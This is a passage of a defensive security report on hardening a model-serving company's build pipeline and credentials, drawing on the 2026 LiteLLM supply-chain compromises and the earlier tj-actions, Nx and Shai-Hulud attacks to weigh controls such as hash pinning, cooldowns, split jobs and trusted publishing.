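Under the third rule, a developer, or someone with a developer's stolen password, could create a new branch, change the job there and get the credential without anyone reviewing the change. The last rule prevents this, provided GitHub requires a second person to approve changes to the main branch. The company can test the last rule by running a harmless job on another branch and checking that the job fails to get a credential.

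If the company gave up its GitHub name, a stranger could register it and create a repository that matched the rule. GitHub can include permanent numeric IDs in the subject to prevent this.

### Which keys the example company can replace

The GPU servers and the pipeline can use temporary credentials for most of their work. The gateway may also pass some requests to an outside model provider.

| Key | Can it be short-lived? | What to do |
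|---|---|---|
| Object storage | Yes | Use the servers' cloud identity, with permission only to read the weights |
| Image registry | Yes, with the cloud's own registry | Use OpenID Connect for uploads and the servers' cloud identity for downloads |
| Model hub, such as Hugging Face | Often not | Limit the token to reading one model, or stop needing it |
| Outside model provider | Often not, if the company connects directly | Limit permissions, spending and source addresses |

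The model hub token is easy to eliminate because the company needs the hub only when it adopts a new model. The company can download the model's files once, copy them to its own storage and delete the token.

The model provider's key is the hardest to replace. Some companies can buy the same model through their cloud provider and use the cloud's temporary credentials. Others should create a separate key for each program, so that they can revoke one without stopping the other programs. A spending cap of $100 a day would limit a thief who went unnoticed for 94 days to $9,400. A thief who reached the cap would also block the company's own requests until the next day, but somebody would probably notice.

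Some providers can also restrict a key to certain source addresses. This suits the gateway, which has a fixed address, but not a hosted runner, whose address keeps changing.

Narrow permissions matter for every permanent key. The 119 GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found gave access to 9,720 repositories in total, and one token gave access to 3,496 of them.

Someone may create a permanent key again because it is quicker. On Google's cloud, an administrator can forbid new service account keys, and Google Cloud's *Want your cloud to be more secure?* explains how to set up an alert in case someone creates one anyway. For programs that still need such a key, the trade publication PPC Land describes another policy that can set a maximum lifetime.

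### Where to keep the remaining secrets

The provider's key and vLLM's API key belong in a secret store, a service that keeps secrets encrypted, releases each one only to permitted programs and records every read. The large cloud companies all sell one, and HashiCorp Vault is a common alternative. A store makes keys easier to replace because an administrator changes the value in one place. It can also create some credentials on request, such as a database login that expires after an hour.

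The gateway can authenticate to the store with its machine's cloud identity or its SPIFFE certificate, so it needs no password. The store can't protect a secret after a program has read it.

Programs also have to pick up the new value. vLLM reads its API key at start-up, so changing the key means loading 600 GB of weights again. The company can restart one server at a time while the gateway uses the new key for the server that has restarted and the old key for the one that hasn't. It should practise replacing this key and every other key in the deployment before one leaks.

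## When the build pipeline itself is compromised

A secret scanner can only find a key that somebody has written down, so it can't detect the theft of a key that never appears in the repository. When a pipeline job needs a key, the build service takes it from encrypted storage and passes it to the runner, usually as an environment variable, a named setting that programs in the job can read. A malicious program in the job can read that variable, or search the runner's memory for the key, and send the key to an attacker.

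Malicious code usually enters a build job through software that the job installs. A typical build downloads hundreds of third-party packages, and some of them run code as soon as they are installed. An attacker who takes over one popular package can reach thousands of pipelines. This happened twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, the open-source gateway.

### How the attackers got the right to publish

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many pipelines run it on every build. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's service accounts to publish a malicious version of the scanner on 19 March 2026.

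Aqua Security had started replacing its credentials on 1 March but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline*, a security vendor's reconstruction, estimates that one token kept working for about 20 days. Replacing keys one at a time is dangerous because an intruder who still has a working credential that can read the new secrets can steal the replacements too.

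LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner on its own code. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the installation script always fetched the newest version of Trivy, without specifying a version or verifying its checksum, so the pipeline automatically installed the malicious release. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), identifies two further causes: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and it held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could therefore read those credentials, although it didn't need them.

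Accounts differ on where the malware found the publishing token. Dholakia and Jaff say it came from environment variables, while the researchers cited in eSecurity Planet's *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack* say it came from the runner's memory. The distinction makes little practical difference, because running the scanner in a separate job would have kept the token out of both.

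The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They didn't need to change the source code on GitHub, so anyone who reviewed it there would have found nothing wrong.

### How long the bad versions were available

The malicious LiteLLM versions were probably available for about two and a half hours, much longer than the roughly 40 minutes given in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware, gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

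PyPI runs the registry, and its figures are consistent with each other. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. If the 119,000 downloads took place over 152 minutes, the rate was about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate, which is plausible if many users had pinned an older version. Over 46 minutes, the rate would be nearly 2,600 a minute, which is higher than the normal rate for all versions combined. PyPI also received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, half an hour after the versions were blocked according to FutureSearch.

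The risk to a build depended partly on the length of the window. Suppose the example company's gateway used LiteLLM and its pipeline installed the newest version once a day at a random time. With a window of 152 minutes, the chance of installing malware that day was 152/1,440, or about 11%, whereas a pipeline that did this every hour was certain to install it.

### What the malware took and from whom

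Version 1.82.8 was more dangerous than 1.82.7 because it included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if the program doesn't use LiteLLM. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Both versions searched for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, settings files, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware also queried the cloud's credential service, then encrypted everything it had collected and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. On a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to read every secret and install a backdoor on every machine. Restricting the infected program's permissions would have limited this step.

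A bug in the malware helped expose it. Each copy started another Python process, which started another copy, until a FutureSearch engineer's machine crashed. The engineer had LiteLLM installed only because a code editor add-on depended on it.

Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were those who ran LiteLLM's official container image, whose build instructions listed exact versions. The number of victims is much less certain than the number of downloads, because one pipeline can download a package dozens of times a day and many downloads of 1.82.7 would never have triggered the malware.

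Ofonagoro (August 2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malware might have exposed credentials from over 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of pipelines. The first figure is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads. However, a company's internal cache can supply many builds from a single download.

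The same group went on to compromise other packages. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy through JavaScript packages and another security scanner to LiteLLM, and then on 27 March to telnyx, a Python package for phone services. The malicious telnyx versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Tokens stolen from one project's pipeline can give access to the next project's, so the campaign could continue for as long as the group kept finding them.

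### The second attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM stopped releasing software for a week and rebuilt its pipeline. According to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, the new pipeline had isolated environments and temporary credentials. Attackers still used it to publish malware on 21 October 2026.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives LiteLLM's own account, which is credible partly because it is so unflattering:

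1. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM committed a settings file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal tool that ran AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file from the history and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked this one.
2. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. The tool only had to propose changes to code, but it held a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the whole organisation.
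3. With that token, the attacker added jobs to internal repositories that collected the pipeline's secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. Reviewers' approval was required, and the attacker couldn't get it, so they used the owner's token to switch the requirement off.
5. One engineer's token started the release and the other approved it.

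The last step would normally have required a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes faster. But as Wang points out, an attacker with an owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

The compromised LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI blocked it at 13:23, and LiteLLM removed the container images an hour later, after waking the people who had access to them. Users of the official image were also exposed this time. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two components that ran whenever Python started. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware could also load more code from outside, so a victim should rebuild the machine as well as replace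 its keys.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and found that someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. They wanted to know which AI models each account could use, which suggests they planned to use or resell the access. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, but nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

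### Earlier attacks on other pipelines

Three attacks in 2025 used similar methods. Two of them compromised tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub's build service that lists which files have changed, and Nx, a build tool for JavaScript. The third was Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. The counts in the table come from the security company Endor Labs for tj-actions, GitGuardian for Nx, and CISA for Shai-Hulud.

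| Attack | Entry point | Scale | Secrets taken | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tj-actions, March 2025 | A stolen token for the project's bot account | Over 23,000 repositories used the add-on; 218 exposed secrets | Values in the runners' memory, mostly GitHub tokens that expired with the job | Monitoring software flagged an unexpected outbound connection |
| Nx, August 2025 | A pipeline job that ran the title of a proposed change as a command | Over 1,000 sets of stolen data | 2,349 different secrets | A user reported it on GitHub |
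| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Stolen maintainers' accounts or tokens; the first one is uncertain | Over 500 packages | GitHub, npm and cloud credentials | Developers and security companies spotted strange new versions |

The malware in the tj-actions add-on printed secrets to the job's log in encoded form, so the usual masking with asterisks didn't hide them. In public repositories, anyone could read those logs. Fewer than 1% of the repositories that used the add-on exposed anything, mainly because secrets leaked only if a job ran during the attack and its log was public. Most of the leaked secrets soon stopped working, which is good evidence for using short-lived credentials.

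Shai-Hulud spread automatically. When it found an npm token on an infected machine, it used the token to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. A second version in November 2025 reached nearly 800 packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that in May 2026 a related attack called "Mini Shai-Hulud" hit more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including one from the model developer Mistral AI.

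### Which controls would have worked

No single control would have stopped all five attacks.

| Control | Where it would have helped most | Where it would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies fixed to a hash | tj-actions, and LiteLLM in March | The entry into Nx's pipeline |
| A delay before adopting new releases | Users of Nx and LiteLLM, and most victims of Shai-Hulud | tj-actions |
| Least permission for each job | The entry into Nx's pipeline | LiteLLM in October |
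| Separate jobs for building and publishing | LiteLLM in March | LiteLLM in October |
| Egress limits on runners | tj-actions, and users of LiteLLM in March | Nx and Shai-Hulud |
| Publishing without stored tokens | LiteLLM in March, and the spread of Shai-Hulud | LiteLLM in October |

The October attack is the hardest to prevent with pipeline settings, because an owner can change them. LiteLLM could have stopped it by revoking the master key in May, or by giving the agent tool a token that could only propose changes to a few repositories. The example company should keep owners' tokens off servers and out of automated tools. It should also alert several people whenever somebody changes a release rule, since the attacker's changes were visible in the logs before the release.

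### Fixing versions and waiting for new ones

Pinning a dependency by hash means recording a code computed from its exact contents, so installation fails if the contents change. A version tag is weaker because its owner can often move it. The tj-actions attackers moved existing tags to their malicious code, and TeamPCP did the same to 75 of the 76 tags of Trivy's GitHub Action. Repositories that had pinned the full hash kept running the old code.

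Python projects can store these hashes in a lock file, which lists every package a build installs. PyPI points out that "pip freeze" isn't enough, because it records versions without hashes. A hash also covers only the file it describes, so a build is still exposed if an add-on with a fixed hash downloads the latest version of another program when it runs, as LiteLLM's own script did with Trivy.

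A fixed hash doesn't help a developer who updates at the wrong moment, so PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a minimum age for new releases, such as three days. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx versions within four hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough. The installers pip and uv can both enforce a cooldown. It would not have helped against tj-actions, because the malicious code appeared under labels that were already old.

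A cooldown probably still works when most people use one, because security companies scan new packages without installing them on real systems. Reports from trusted scanners led PyPI to block telnyx automatically. However, the March malware was discovered when a victim's machine crashed, and it might have stayed hidden for longer if everyone had waited three days before installing it. That is a reason to make the cooldown days instead of hours.

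The more serious drawback of a cooldown is that it delays security updates. If the example company updates its packages once a week, a fix waits 3.5 days on average. A three-day cooldown raises that to 6.5 days. By comparison, the first attack on a decoy running LMDeploy came 12.5 hours after the flaw was widely listed. The company should exempt known security fixes from the cooldown, as Dependabot and Renovate, two popular update tools, do by default. Attackers could exploit this exemption by disguising malware as a security fix, so a person should review exempted updates before they reach the GPU servers.

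### Dividing the pipeline into jobs

LiteLLM now runs its tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. The example company could divide its pipeline in much the same way:

| Job | Credential | Allowed outbound connections |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and security scans | None | The company's package mirror |
| Building the image | None | The company's package mirror |
| Uploading the image | Temporary, for one image repository | The image registry |
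| Deploying | Temporary, for restarting the servers | The deployment service |

The jobs also need to fetch code and pass files to each other through the build service. The package mirror is a server that holds approved copies of outside packages, so the company can apply the cooldown in one place for all builds. The only outside code the upload job should run is the upload program, pinned to a hash.

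The secret scanners belong in the first job because they are third-party programs too. An attacker could take over Gitleaks or TruffleHog just as TeamPCP took over Trivy.

Each job should also get as little access to the repository as possible. In the Nx attack, the vulnerable job ran on changes that strangers proposed, yet it had enough permission to start the publishing job, which held the npm token. PyPI advises projects to avoid "pull_request_target", the GitHub setting that makes this possible, and never to insert a title or branch name directly into a command.

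Dividing the pipeline protects credentials but not the software it produces. If a malicious package enters the build job, it will find no keys there, but it will still end up in the finished image and run on the GPU servers. The servers' egress rules are then the main obstacle to the package sending data out.

Egress limits on runners work best against malware that connects to an unfamiliar address. A list of allowed destinations would have blocked the March malware's connection to the imitation LiteLLM domain and stopped the tj-actions malware from downloading part of its code. The Nx and Shai-Hulud malware is harder to block because it uploaded stolen secrets to public repositories on GitHub, and most runners need access to GitHub. The company's cloud firewall doesn't cover hosted runners, so the company would need either its own runners or a connection filter on each hosted one.

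### Publishing without stored tokens

PyPI's "Trusted Publishers" replace a permanent publishing token with a temporary one, which PyPI issues only to a named pipeline job. Once a project deletes its old tokens, an attacker who infects a maintainer's laptop finds no permanent PyPI token to steal.

FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the March attack. It would certainly have removed the token that the attackers stole. But LiteLLM ran its pipeline on CircleCI, a build service that PyPI did not list as a supported platform in April 2026, so LiteLLM would first have had to move its publishing job elsewhere. It has since moved that job to GitHub.

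In October the attacker instead gained control of the publishing job. PyPI can check that a request comes from the right job, but not whether the people who started and approved the job were using their own accounts. For a small project, the best addition is probably a hardware key that a person must touch for each release, as long as nobody can waive that requirement.

### What a signed build record proves

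SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for records that describe how software was built. A record names the source code, the build service and the build instructions, and gives the hash of the result. At the first of the three build levels, the record only has to exist. At the second, the build service signs it. At the third, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the commands the build runs.

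In March, the attackers uploaded their files from outside the pipeline, so they could not have obtained a valid record for them. LiteLLM began adding SLSA records only after the attack. If it had published them earlier and users had required them, users' installers would have rejected both versions.

In October, by contrast, LiteLLM's own pipeline ["built, signed and published"](LiteLLM) the malware.

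A SLSA record for that release would have been genuine, but it might still have exposed the attack, because the release system had fetched its code from the wrong repository. A user would have noticed only if the record listed that repository and the user's installer compared it with the expected one.

A record also can't show that the source code is harmless, that its dependencies are safe, or that an honest person approved the release, and neither can a signature. Since November, LiteLLM has signed its container images using the pipeline job's identity instead of a stored key. This leaves no signing key to steal, but an attacker who controls the job can still get a valid signature.

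### How many projects use these controls

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM. Of these, 88% accepted the malicious March versions, and only 9% required one exact version. A package that others build on normally accepts a range of versions, because exact requirements from several packages would often conflict. The person who builds the final application is supposed to fix the versions in a lock file, so these figures make developers look more careless than they are.

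PyPI's estimate is a better guide to actual practice. PyPI calculates from the download rate during the attack that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. The estimate still counts downloads rather than companies, so it gives extra weight to pipelines that reinstall everything on each run.

*Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., 2022) found that 99.8% of the GitHub pipeline definitions studied had more access than they needed. Most had kept GitHub's default, which allowed jobs to change the repository. GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations in 2023, so the share is probably lower now, but older projects may still have the old setting.

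There is little direct evidence of how much these controls reduce attacks. The two LiteLLM incidents allow a rough comparison, since both happened on a weekday at about the same hour. Users downloaded the malicious versions about 780 times a minute in March and about 480 times a minute in October. The drop is only weak evidence that more users had pinned their versions after the first attack, because PyPI made the first count and Wiz the second, and LiteLLM's overall popularity may have changed in between.
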